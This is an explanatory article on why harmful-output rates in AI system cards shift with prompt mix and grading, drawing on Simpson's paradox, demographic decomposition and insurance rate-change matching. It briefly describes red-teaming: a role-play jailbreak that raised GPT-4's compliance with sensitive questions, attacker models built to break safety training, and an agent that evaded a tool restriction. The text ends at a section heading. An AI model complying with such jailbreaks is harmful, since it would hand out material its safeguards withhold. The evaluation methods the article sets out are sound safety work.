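# Comparing harmful-output rates across AI model releases: separating changes in the model from changes in the prompts

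## How a harmful-output rate can change when the model does not

Companies that build large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new version for harmful outputs before release. They ask it for things it should refuse, such as threats or help with fraud, and count how often it complies. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results in a system card, usually beside figures for earlier versions. Often the company has also changed the prompts or the scoring rules, or different people are now using the model, so the difference between two figures doesn't show how much safer or more dangerous the model itself became.

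A *release* here means a version of a model that a developer makes available to users, together with its settings and its system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation). Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests with no system prompt, and to 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The failure rate therefore fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, although the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) were the same.

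### From prompts to a percentage

The *harmful-output rate* is the share of a model's responses to a specified set of prompts that a specified *grader*, either a person or a model, marks as harmful. If the model answers each of n prompts once and the grader gives response i a label yᵢ of 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise, the rate is (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n. Developers tend to report the percentage of responses that were not harmful, so a "harmless response rate" of 97% is a harmful-output rate of 3%.

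Developers have a lot of discretion in choosing prompts and grading responses. For its September figures, Anthropic used prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and graded responses conservatively to catch more kinds of failure. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose for a drug but then described how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this sort discouraged drug use, but the grader still flagged them for their procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them, which would have lowered the harmful-output rate with no change in the model's responses.

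The rate also depends on whether a developer counts conversations or messages. In its tests with long conversations, Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead reports the share of individual messages that comply with policy in simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm. A conversation with one bad reply out of ten would have a 100% failure rate by Anthropic's count and a 10% failure rate by OpenAI's.

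### Where the prompts come from

The *prompt mix* is how a set of prompts is distributed over topics, difficulty, languages, users and conversation lengths. It depends mostly on how the developer obtained the prompts, and developers use several methods at once.

**Fixed benchmarks** are lists of questions that stay the same from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports how Claude Opus 4.1 did on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public test from 2021 for stereotypes about age, race and other traits. Anthropic was still using the test for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A fixed list is ideal for comparing releases until the models get nearly everything right. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), recent models scored so close to perfectly on OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests that the set had become too easy to show small changes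 in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing those results and use a harder set instead.

**Past failures.** The harder set, Production Benchmarks, consists of difficult conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Collecting failures also tilts the comparison against the older model. Suppose two equally safe releases each fail on one prompt in twenty, but on unrelated prompts. If both are tested on the prompts that the old release failed, the old one fails every time and the new one fails about one time in twenty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a somewhat similar set of adversarial prompts, which OpenAI had attacker models write to get earlier GPT models to abandon their safety training. Those earlier models refuse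 less often than Astra on this set, as OpenAI tells readers to expect.

**Random samples of real conversations** come closest to what users see. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of its predecessor's recent traffic and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100. A sample like this depends on who is using the product. When OpenAI tested GPT-5's main model for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), the score on a fixed set of messages fell by 64% from GPT-4o. In random samples of live responses, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The fixed-set figure is an average score and the live figures are frequencies, which may explain part of the difference between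 them but can't explain the difference between free and paying users.

**Prompt sets revised at each release.** Anthropic revises its main test as its policies change. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, released three months apart, it added policy areas and replaced a few prompts, and it ran a shortened version of the test for Opus 4.1 in English only. It also ran Opus 4 on the new test, where Opus 4 scored 97.27% harmless and Opus 4.1 scored 98.76%. In a larger revision in September 2026, Anthropic retired its test of help with online influence operations and introduced one with sixteen scenarios, which counts partial assistance towards a harmful outcome as harmful.

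Published figures for a model can also change after its release. Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.51% for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai in a July 2026 card and 99.54% in a September card. The implied harmful-output rate fell by more than two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, for a model with the same name. Both cards include a general note that results for previous models vary because of "routine evaluation updates", but Anthropic does not explain this change. It seems unlikely that Anthropic replaced all the prompts, since Fable 5's figure without a system prompt is 96.94% in both cards and the claude.ai figures for two other models did not change either. A revised system prompt for Fable 5 would fit these results better, though that is a guess.

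OpenAI advises against directly comparing scores in older cards with those in the newest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It also publishes new scores for earlier models, but these may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first launched.

### A rate that rises while the model improves

Suppose a developer tests its models on ordinary and adversarial prompts. The new release produces harmful outputs less often on both kinds, but the developer has added many more adversarial prompts since the last test, perhaps because the old test had become too easy.

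| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs on ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Harmful outputs on adversarial prompts | 8% | 6% |
| Ordinary / adversarial share of the test | 90 / 10 | 70 / 30 |
| Raw harmful-output rate | 0.98% | 1.87% |

The raw rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by the prompt mix:

- Old release: 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 8% = 0.18% + 0.80% = 0.98%
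- New release: 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 6% = 0.07% + 1.80% = 1.87%

In a test of 100,000 prompts, the old release produces 980 harmful outputs, 800 from 10,000 adversarial prompts and 180 from ordinary ones. The new release, tested on the same number of prompts, produces 1,870, of which 1,800 come from 30,000 adversarial prompts and 70 from ordinary ones. The new model's failure rate is lower on both adversarial prompts (6%, down from 8%) and ordinary prompts (0.1%, down from 0.2%), but its overall rate nearly doubles because three times as many of its prompts are adversarial. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

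The mix can also make a worse release look better. If the new release were worse on both types, at 0.3% and 9%, but the developer tested it on a 95/5 mix, its raw rate would be about 0.74%, below the old release's 0.98%. A reader who sees only the two raw rates can't tell whether the model got better or worse. Separating the change in the model from the change in the mix requires the rates for each type, or some way of comparing both releases on the same prompts.

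Insurers face the same problem when they compare average premiums between years. An insurer's average premium rises if it charges more for the same cover, but also if it keeps its prices the same and sells more policies to risky customers. Managers want to know the first effect, which insurers call rate change, but the raw average combines the two. In *Defining and estimating stochastic rate change in a dynamic general insurance portfolio*, Ramsahai (2018) treats the mix of policies as a confounder, because it varies from year to year and also influences the premium. Ramsahai favours comparing policies from one year with similar policies from the other. For language models, releases correspond to years, prompts to policies, and whether an output is harmful to the premium.

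### The ChatGPT dispute of 2023

The best-known case of a test's composition being mistaken for a change in a model involves accuracy rather than harm. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test of 500 questions, each asking whether a given number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The press immediately reported the GPT-4 result. Fortune's headline described a drop from 98% to 2% (Confino, 2023, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem ...*).

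Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, then noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, which Chen and colleagues had not mentioned. The right answer was therefore always "yes". Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes, with no factor below 30, so that the models could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. All four versions usually skipped the arithmetic. A typical answer from the March GPT-4 listed the possible divisors correctly, then asserted without checking that none of them worked.

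The result depended entirely on the choice of numbers. Let p be the share of primes in the test. A model that always answers "prime" scores p, and one that always answers "composite" scores 1 − p, so switching from the first to the second changes accuracy by 1 − 2p. Accuracy falls by 100 percentage points if all the numbers are prime and stays the same if half are. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so on numbers drawn at random from that range, the same switch would have looked like an improvement of 78 points.

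This case differs slightly from the invented example, because both versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions and so the mix did not change. But the questions were all of one type, and people read the result as a measure of mathematical ability in general. Narayanan and Kapoor did not deny that something had changed, but they argued that only the model's behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt) had shifted, not its capability (what it is able to do). A change in behaviour can still break a product built on the old behaviour. A revised version of the study appeared on 1 August 2023 in response to the critique.

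The original study also included a test more relevant to harmful output, and its results varied widely with the type of prompt. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in a popular jailbreak, a story that casts the model as an amoral chatbot with no filter, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-4 had improved a great deal on both types of prompt. But if the March version had been tested on the plain questions alone, and the June version on a set in which two thirds of the questions came with the jailbreak, the share answered would have risen from 21% to about 22%.

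## Defining the change: which prompts should both releases be judged on?

Comparing the two releases in the invented example fairly requires judging both on the same mix of prompts, the *target mix*. The *matched change* is the difference between their harmful-output rates on that mix. The old test's mix and the new test's mix are both reasonable targets, but they give matched changes of different sizes. For some pairs of releases, the choice of mix also changes which release has the lower rate.

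### From premiums to prompts

Ramsahai defines rate change using the premium charged for a policy (W), the policy's characteristics, such as its deductible (X), and the year (T), which is 0 for the earlier year and 1 for the later one. Ramsahai treats W as random because two policies with identical terms can get different premiums in the same year, depending on the underwriter's judgement and the state of the market. The definition is therefore based on the expected premium for a policy with characteristics X in year T.

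Averaging this over all the policies in a portfolio gives μ(T∣T′), the average premium if the insurer had written the portfolio of year T′ in year T. μ(0∣0) and μ(1∣1) are the average premiums that customers actually paid. The other two averages are hypothetical. For instance, μ(0∣1) is what this year's customers would have paid on average at last year's prices. The rate change for the portfolio of year T′ is the difference or ratio between μ(1∣T′) and μ(0∣T′). The raw comparison instead compares μ(1∣1) with μ(0∣0).

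Each symbol has a counterpart for language models:

| Symbol | Insurance | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| W | Premium for a policy | 1 if the grader marks the response harmful, 0 if not |
| X | Characteristics of the policy | Characteristics of the prompt, such as topic, difficulty and language |
| T | Year that sets the price | Release that answers the prompt |
| T′ | Year that supplies the portfolio | Release whose test supplies the prompt mix |
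| μ(T∣T′) | Average premium for the portfolio of year T′ at the prices of year T | Harmful-output rate of release T on the prompt mix of release T′ |
| μ(1∣T′) − μ(0∣T′) | Rate change | Matched change |

Outcomes are random here too, because a model samples its words, so the same prompt can get a harmful reply on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, use the same structure, with the prompt as context, the choice of model as treatment and the graded result as outcome. In one of their examples, a system sends hard questions to a large model and easy ones to a small model, so the large model may look worse in the logs because its questions were harder. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, write μ(1∣0) as r(new → old), with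 the arrow pointing from the model to the source of the prompts.

W has to mean the same thing for both releases, or the comparison will be invalid whatever target mix is used. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss an earlier study that measured success differently for two ways of getting a Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests. The study reported success on 89% of requests for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it sampled 392 responses per request for its own method and kept the most promising one, while it sampled only one for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one. The definition of W therefore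 has to state the number of attempts per prompt as well as the grader.

### Old mix, new mix or pooled mix

The invented example already contains μ(0∣0) = 0.98% and μ(1∣1) = 1.87%. The other two rates come from putting each release's results on the other release's mix:

- New release on the old mix: 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 6% = 0.69%
- Old release on the new mix: 0.70 × 0.2% + 0.30 × 8% = 2.54%

A third option is to pool the two tests. If they contain equal numbers of prompts, the pooled mix is 80/20.

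| Target mix (ordinary / adversarial) | Old release | New release | Matched change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test (90 / 10) | 0.98% | 0.69% | −0.29 points |
| New test (70 / 30) | 2.54% | 1.87% | −0.67 points |
| Pooled (80 / 20) | 1.76% | 1.28% | −0.48 points |

Each of the three rows is correct for a different question. The old mix suits a developer who is deciding whether to replace a model and expects people to keep asking what they ask now. The new mix suits someone who wants to know, after the switch, how the old model would have handled today's prompts. Ramsahai calls the insurance versions of these comparisons prospective and historical rate change, and says that insurers usually want the figure for one particular year's portfolio.

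The pooled mix is harder to justify. Neither release faced that mix, and it depends on the sizes of the two tests. If the developer ran 100,000 prompts on the old release and 300,000 on the new one, the pooled mix would be 75/25 and the matched change about −0.58 points. Running more prompts of the same kind would make the model appear to have improved more.

None of these necessarily resembles what people send to the model. If a is the share of adversarial prompts in the target mix, the matched change in this example is −0.1 − 1.9a points. With 1% adversarial prompts, which might be closer to everyday use, the rate falls from 0.28% to 0.16%, a matched change of only −0.12 points. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) describes how to reweight test scores to match the mix of a particular deployment. This works only if the test includes every kind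 of prompt in the deployment, because reweighting can't supply results for kinds of prompts that weren't tested.

### Splitting the raw difference

The raw difference in the example is +0.89 points. Subtracting the matched change leaves the *mix effect*, the part that comes from the change in prompts. The split depends on which change comes first:

- Change the release, then the prompts: 0.98% → 0.69% → 1.87%. The matched change is −0.29 points and the mix effect is +1.18.
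- Change the prompts, then the release: 0.98% → 2.54% → 1.87%. The mix effect is +1.56 points and the matched change is −0.67.

Demographers have split rates in this way since at least 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method for comparing death rates between populations with different age mixes. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formulas. To get the part due to the death rates themselves, she multiplied the difference in each age group's death rate by that group's average share of the two populations. To get the part due to the age mix, she multiplied the difference in each group's share by its average death rate. For the two releases, this gives:

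- Matched change: 0.80 × (−0.1) + 0.20 × (−2) = −0.48 points
- Mix effect: 0.15 × (−0.20) + 7 × 0.20 = +1.37 points

Unlike pooling, Kitagawa's average gives the two mixes equal weight however many prompts each test contains. The two methods give the same matched change when the tests are the same size.

Kitagawa's three-part version explains why the two orders disagree. Starting from the old release, the change in the model contributes −0.29 points on the old prompts, and the change in the prompts contributes +1.56 points at the old rates. These sum to +1.27, which is 0.38 more than the actual change. The remaining −0.38 is an interaction, which arises because the new release improved most on adversarial prompts and these are now more common. Changing the release first puts the interaction in the mix effect, changing the prompts first puts it in the matched change, and there is no arithmetic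 reason to prefer either order.

The method needs only the harmful-output rate for each type of prompt and that type's share of all prompts. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can therefore use it without access to individual records, which helps when the records are confidential. An outsider could also use it to compare two system cards, separating changes in the model from changes in the prompts without seeing the prompts. Both cards would have to give the rate and the number of prompts for each category, and the categories would have to mean the same thing in both.

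Economists call a more general version the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after two 1973 papers on wage gaps. It uses regression, so it can handle characteristics that don't fall into neat categories. The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of factors and populations. It also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may strongly predict whether someone is poor, yet explain little of the change in poverty between two years if the racial mix barely changed. Similarly, adversarial wording can be the best predictor of a harmful reply and still contribute nothing to the mix effect if the share of adversarial prompts in the test stayed the same.

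Machine-learning researchers have applied the idea to models that perform worse on new data. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict employment from demographics. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They attributed about 6.3 points of the drop to a different relationship between demographics and employment, and about 2.1 to a different mix of people. They used the same model in both states, but the algebra is the same when a new release changes the model.

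Cai and colleagues use a different target mix from Kitagawa's. They compare the two datasets on a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both. If a type of prompt has share p in the old test and q in the new one, its weight is proportional to pq / (p + q). In the invented example, the shared mix is 84% ordinary and 16% adversarial, which gives a matched change of −0.40 points. The mix effect then has two parts. Moving from the old mix to the shared one at the old release's rates adds 0.47 points, and moving from the shared mix to the new one at the new release's rates adds 0.83.

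A shared distribution helps when one test contains scenarios that the other lacks. Anthropic's September 2026 test of influence operations, for instance, replaced an earlier one. If the old release was never tested on the new scenarios, nobody can calculate its rate on the new mix from the recorded results. The shared distribution gives those scenarios a weight of zero, so the releases can still be compared on the rest. However, the matched change then doesn't cover the new scenarios, which may be the ones that worried the developer most.

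### Differences and ratios

On the old mix, the new release's rate is 0.29 points lower than the old release's, or 30% lower (0.69 / 0.98 = 0.70). On the new mix, it is 0.67 points lower, or 26% lower (1.87 / 2.54 = 0.74). The new mix therefore shows a larger improvement in points but a smaller one in percentage terms.

This happens because the new release halved the rate on ordinary prompts but cut it by only a quarter on adversarial ones. In points, the rate fell by 2 on adversarial prompts and by 0.1 on ordinary ones. A target mix with more adversarial prompts therefore gives a larger difference in points but a smaller relative reduction, closer to the 25% for adversarial prompts.

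A difference is better for estimating consequences. A fall of 0.29 points means 290 fewer harmful responses per 100,000 prompts. Ratios are useful for rare harms, where a fall from 0.02% to 0.01% is easy to miss in a table of differences. But a ratio depends on whether the developer counts harmful or harmless responses. The same change is a 30% fall in harmful responses or a 0.3% rise in harmless ones, from 99.02% to 99.31%. A ratio is also undefined if the old release had no failures. Ramsahai says that the rate change for the pooled portfolio is the average of the two years' rate changes, which is true for differences but only approximately true for ratios. In the example, the average of the two ratios is 0.720 and the ratio on the pooled mix is 0.727.

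### When the two mixes disagree

So far the choice of target has affected only the size of the improvement. The matched change is a weighted average of the changes on each type of prompt, so a release that improves on every type improves on every mix of them. If the release gets worse on even one type, the choice of target can also determine whether the matched change is an improvement.

Suppose the new release produces harmful outputs on 6% of adversarial prompts, as before, but on 0.5% of ordinary ones, up from the old release's 0.2%. Perhaps the developer trained it hard against attacks and damaged something else.

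| Target mix (ordinary / adversarial) | Old release | New release | Matched change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test (90 / 10) | 0.98% | 1.05% | +0.07 points |
| New test (70 / 30) | 2.54% | 2.15% | −0.39 points |

The new release is slightly worse on the old mix and clearly better on the new one. The two releases would do equally well on a mix with about 13% adversarial prompts. Kitagawa's average gives −0.16 points, which hides the fact that the two mixes give opposite results.

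Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues looked for such reversals in real data in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026). They split the gap in death rates between men and women in intensive care into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and a part due to different death rates among similar patients. They did this for 139 subsets of the patients, using each sex in turn as the reference. With a standard linear model, switching the reference changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, although only two of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. The part due to patients' condition reversed in 11 subsets, so at least 16 of the 27 involved the other part, which corresponds to the matched change. More flexible models produced more reversals, and one produced them in 76 subsets, 19 of them significant. Quintero and colleagues also show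 that reversals can persist with unlimited data. They recommend always reporting both versions and object to averaging them, because averaging figures with opposite signs hides the conflict.

For language models, the evidence on reversals comes from tests of ability rather than harm, and it is mixed. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 models on questions from dozens of existing tests. In 29.5% of pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports. But *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) found no change in ranking when it scored models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions in many subjects, using three target mixes fixed in advance. One mix weighted all subjects equally, another weighted them by their number of questions, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores varied, but the best model led the second by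 9.8 to 10.7 points on all three mixes, so reversing them would have taken a much more lopsided mix.

Successive releases from one developer can be far closer than that. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were 1.5 points apart on Anthropic's test of harmful requests. A small overall gap can result from larger gains and losses that nearly cancel. Among pairs of models with similar total scores in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the median gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points within a typical subject. Reversals between neighbouring releases are therefore plausible, though how often they happen on tests of harmful output is not known.

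Whether the new release in the table is safer depends on how much weight adversarial prompts get. One option is to weight them by their share of actual use, since that is where people get hurt. If 1% of real prompts are adversarial, the old release produces harmful outputs at a rate of 0.28% and the new one at 0.56%. The new release is then twice as bad, and it did well on the new test because that test includes far more attacks than users send. Another option is to give attacks more weight than their share of use, since a successful one may do much more damage than an ordinary mistake. Both are reasonable ways to define "safer". The developer can at least choose the target mix before seeing the results, and publish the rates for each type of prompt so that readers can apply their own mix.

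### Counting some harms more than others

An unweighted rate treats an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as equal. Giving each type of harmful output a severity weight changes the matched change in much the same way as changing the mix. Let s be the severity of a typical harmful response to an adversarial prompt, relative to one to an ordinary prompt. The weighted matched changes for the hard case are:

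- On the old mix: 0.90 × 0.3 − 0.10 × 2 × s = 0.27 − 0.20s
- On the new mix: 0.70 × 0.3 − 0.30 × 2 × s = 0.21 − 0.60s

If s is above 1.35, the new release is safer on both mixes. If s is below 0.35, it is less safe on both. A value that low could be right if the ordinary prompts come from people in distress and the adversarial ones from bored teenagers. Between those values, which release is safer depends on the mix. With only 1% adversarial prompts, s would have to be about 15 for the new release to be safer. That could be reasonable if the attacks seek help with weapons, but someone would have to justify the number.

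A fixed weight for each type also assumes that the two releases' failures are equally serious, which may be wrong. Suppose the old release fails on 8% of adversarial prompts and its failures have an average severity of 2, while the new one fails on 6% and its failures average 3. The failure rate falls by a quarter, but the total severity per 100 prompts rises from 16 to 18. To detect this, the grader has to score each response for severity instead of just marking it harmful or harmless.

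*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) shows how a yes-or-no grade can miss a serious failure. The study tested AI agents, models that can act through software tools, and graded the severity of the worst action in each run. With a defence that restricted the agent's tools, the attack success rate fell to zero, but in one run (2% of the total) the agent still reached level 4 on the severity scale through a channel the defence had left open.

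Severity can also depend on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores advice on two seven-point scales, one for how bad the potential harm is and one for how likely that user is to suffer it. Telling someone to confront their partner alone may be poor advice for most people, but it gets the top likelihood score if the user is a victim of domestic violence. The user's circumstances therefore belong in X, along with the topic and the wording. Otherwise a new release could seem to give more dangerous advice just because more vulnerable people had started using it.

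Scores like these are hard to average meaningfully. A 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad, and assigning different numbers to the same seven levels could change which release looks safer. Publishing the number of responses at each level, for each type of prompt, would let readers check whether the result depends on the numbers chosen.

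## How insurers match policies to measure premium change

For the two invented releases, each hypothetical rate took one line of arithmetic, because there were only two types of prompt, each with a known rate. Insurers usually have a harder calculation. A car policy combines the driver's age and claims record with the vehicle, the region and many other factors, so many combinations occur only once. Insurers also can't go back and sell this year's policies at last year's prices, so to estimate μ(0∣1), what this year's customers would have paid last year, they have to use premiums that other customers paid.

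### Comparing renewals and re-rating old policies

Insurers have traditionally used one of two shortcuts to measure premium change. They compare each renewed policy with its earlier version, or they *re-rate* old policies, which means calculating what they would cost under today's price list. Bodoff explains in *Measuring Rate Change* (2009) how both methods have problems when an insurer's business is changing.

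Re-rating needs a price list that predicts what policyholders pay. In commercial insurance, underwriters use a lot of judgement to set the final premium, so the price list can be a poor guide. Re-rating also measures the premium change on the old portfolio, which may be of little interest if the insurer now sells different policies.

Comparing renewals uses real premiums, but a policy's terms can change when it renews. In one of Bodoff's examples, a chain of shops renews with 11% less floor space and a deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears) of 250,000 instead of zero. Its premium falls by a third, from 13.5 million to just under 9 million. Bodoff adjusts the old premium for the smaller floor space and assumes that the deductible halves expected losses. The new cover would then have cost 6 million at the old rates, so the price of equivalent cover has risen by 50%. This figure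 depends heavily on the assumption about the deductible, and would be 12% if the deductible reduced expected losses by only a third.

Policies that disappear or arrive between the two years are a further problem, and price changes help to cause them, since business tends to grow where prices fall and shrink where they rise. Bodoff gives an example with two classes of truck:

| | Old year | New year |
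|---|---|---|
| Red trucks | 600 at 20,000 each | 360 at 24,000 each |
| Green trucks | 400 at 10,000 each | 560 at 8,000 each |
| Average premium | 16,000 | 14,261 |

The average premium fell by 10.9%, although premiums rose by 20% for red trucks and fell by 20% for green trucks. Averaging these two changes gives a rise of 10.0% when weighted by the old premiums and 6.3% when weighted by the new ones. Bodoff prefers to compare the 13.12 million actually charged for the new year's trucks with the 12.8 million they would have cost to insure at the old prices, a rise of 2.5%.

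In the notation used earlier, the 2.5% is μ(1∣1) / μ(0∣1) − 1, the rate change for the new portfolio. Bodoff regards the other three figures as imprecise, but the 10.0% is exactly right for the old portfolio, whose premium would have risen from 16 million to 17.6 million at the new prices. Only the 6.3% is the rate change for neither portfolio, because its weights already include the price changes and so give red trucks too much weight.

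Leaving out new customers can also distort the result, because they may pay different prices from loyal ones. *Evaluation Paper 25/2* (2025), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, reports that new customers with a typical level of risk paid an average of £285 for motor insurance, while those who had stayed for more than five years paid £370. Some insurers raised premiums every year for customers who seemed unlikely to leave, until the regulator banned the practice from January 2022. With pricing like this, a comparison of renewals shows an increase every year even if the insurer never changes its pricing rules, because each renewing customer has stayed a year longer.

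### Matching by deductible

Ramsahai's alternative is to compare each policy with a similar one from the other year, regardless of who bought it. In a small example, each year has ten policies, and the deductible is the only characteristic that matters. The aim is to find the rate change for the later year's portfolio.

| Policy | Deductible in earlier year ($ million) | Deductible in later year ($ million) | Earlier policy used as match |
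|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | a |
| b | 10 | 10 | b |
| c | 10 | 10 | c |
| d | 2 | 5 | e |
| e | 5 | 5 | e |
| f | 2 | not renewed | none |
| g | 10 | 10 | g |
| h | 2 | 2 | h |
| i | 1 | 1 | i |
| j | 2 | not renewed | none |
| k | new | 2 | j |
| l | new | 10 | g |

Seven policies renew unchanged and serve as their own matches. Policy d's deductible rose from $2 million to $5 million, so its best match is the earlier version of e, which also had a $5 million deductible, rather than its own earlier version. The new policies k and l have no earlier versions, so they are matched with j and g. Policy f is left out because it isn't the best match for any policy in the later year.

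Ramsahai doesn't give premiums for these policies, but some invented ones show what the matching achieves. Suppose the price rose by 20% for a $5 million deductible and by 10% for the others:

| Deductible | Policies, earlier → later | Premium, earlier → later ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 → 2 | 100 → 110 |
| $2 million | 4 → 2 | 80 → 88 |
| $5 million | 1 → 2 | 50 → 60 |
| $10 million | 3 → 4 | 30 → 33 |

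The raw average premium falls by 1.8%, from 66 to 64.8, because customers moved towards policies with high deductibles, which are cheaper. Comparing all eight renewals with their own earlier versions gives a rise of 5.4%, which is too low because d's premium fell from 80 to 60 when its deductible went up. Leaving d out gives 11.2%, which is closer but gives too little weight to the $5 million deductible, where prices rose most. The matched earlier policies have an average premium of 58, so the correct figure for the later portfolio is 64.8 / 58, a rise of 11.7%.

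Matching works because the matched earlier policies have the later year's mix of deductibles and the earlier year's prices, so their average premium is μ(0∣1).

The example uses policies e and g twice each, which statisticians call matching *with replacement*. This gives the closest matches, but if e's premium happened to be unusually high, the error would count twice. Matching *without replacement* uses each earlier policy at most once. Here, matching all ten later policies this way would use all ten earlier policies and give the raw −1.8% again, so it would help only if some policies were left out. Also requiring identical deductibles leaves eight pairs and a rise of 11.0%, but those eight no longer have quite the same mix as the later portfolio. The insurer also needs a rule for ties. Policy l is equally close to b, c and g, so the insurer can pick one at random or give each a weight of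 one third.

### Matching on many characteristics

As an insurer matches on more characteristics, it finds fewer identical policies and has to decide which differences to accept. Ramsahai matches on characteristics that are related to both the premium and the year. A characteristic that barely affects the premium can be ignored even if it changed a lot between years, because matching on it removes little bias and makes good matches harder to find. For a few characteristics, such as the class of vehicle, Ramsahai requires an exact match.

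The next step is to estimate each policy's *propensity score*, the probability that a policy with its characteristics belongs to the later year. In the small example, two of the three policies with a $5 million deductible are from the later year, so their score is 2/3. The score for a $2 million deductible is 1/3. With many characteristics, most combinations are too rare to count this way, so analysts usually fit a logistic regression:

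log(e / (1 − e)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here e is the score, the x's are the policy's characteristics, and the b's are estimated from the data. Ramsahai matches policies on the value of the right-hand side of the equation instead of on e. On that scale, the gap between scores of 0.98 and 0.99 is about 18 times the gap between 0.50 and 0.51.

The score is useful because it reduces many characteristics to one number. Suppose that young drivers with small cars and old drivers with large cars both have a score of 0.6. Three fifths of each group then come from the later year, so the ratio between the groups is the same in both years. An insurer that matches on the score alone can therefore expect the same mix in both years, even if it sometimes pairs a young driver with an old one.

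Insurers can also use the score to weight policies instead of matching them. Giving each earlier policy a weight of e / (1 − e) makes the earlier portfolio resemble the later one. In the small example, the weights are 1, 1/2, 2 and 4/3 for the four deductibles, and the weighted average premium is 58, the same as with matching.

Matching on the score alone works well only on average, so Ramsahai recommends matching on the individual characteristics too. This requires a measure of how different two policies are overall. The most common is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

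distance(i, j) = √[(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ)]

The vectors xᵢ and xⱼ list the two policies' characteristics, and S is the matrix of variances and covariances. If the characteristics are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that characteristic's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 years for drivers' ages and 4 years for vehicles' ages. A candidate whose driver is 12 years older, with a car of the same age, is at a distance of 1. A candidate whose driver is 6 years older, with a car 4 years newer, is at √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.12, so the first is the better match. The insurer can set a maximum distance, called a *caliper*, and leave a policy unmatched if no candidate is within it, with a caliper of zero allowing only identical policies.

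The Mahalanobis distance treats a standard deviation of one characteristic as equal to a standard deviation of any other, which may not produce the best balance. Ramsahai therefore also uses a genetic algorithm, developed by Jasjeet Sekhon, to search for better weights. The algorithm matches the policies using each weighting in a batch and measures how similar the two years' portfolios become. It then generates a new batch from the more successful weightings and repeats the process. Ramsahai used batches of 2,000 weightings and a limit of 500 rounds, stopping early after five rounds without improvement. The search took less than an hour on a desktop computer.

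The insurer then checks the *balance*, which is how similar the distributions of characteristics are in the two matched groups. It also has to compare the matched later policies with the full later portfolio, in case the policies it couldn't match were unusual. If both checks are satisfactory, it compares the two groups' average premiums to get the rate change.

### French car insurance, 2003 to 2004

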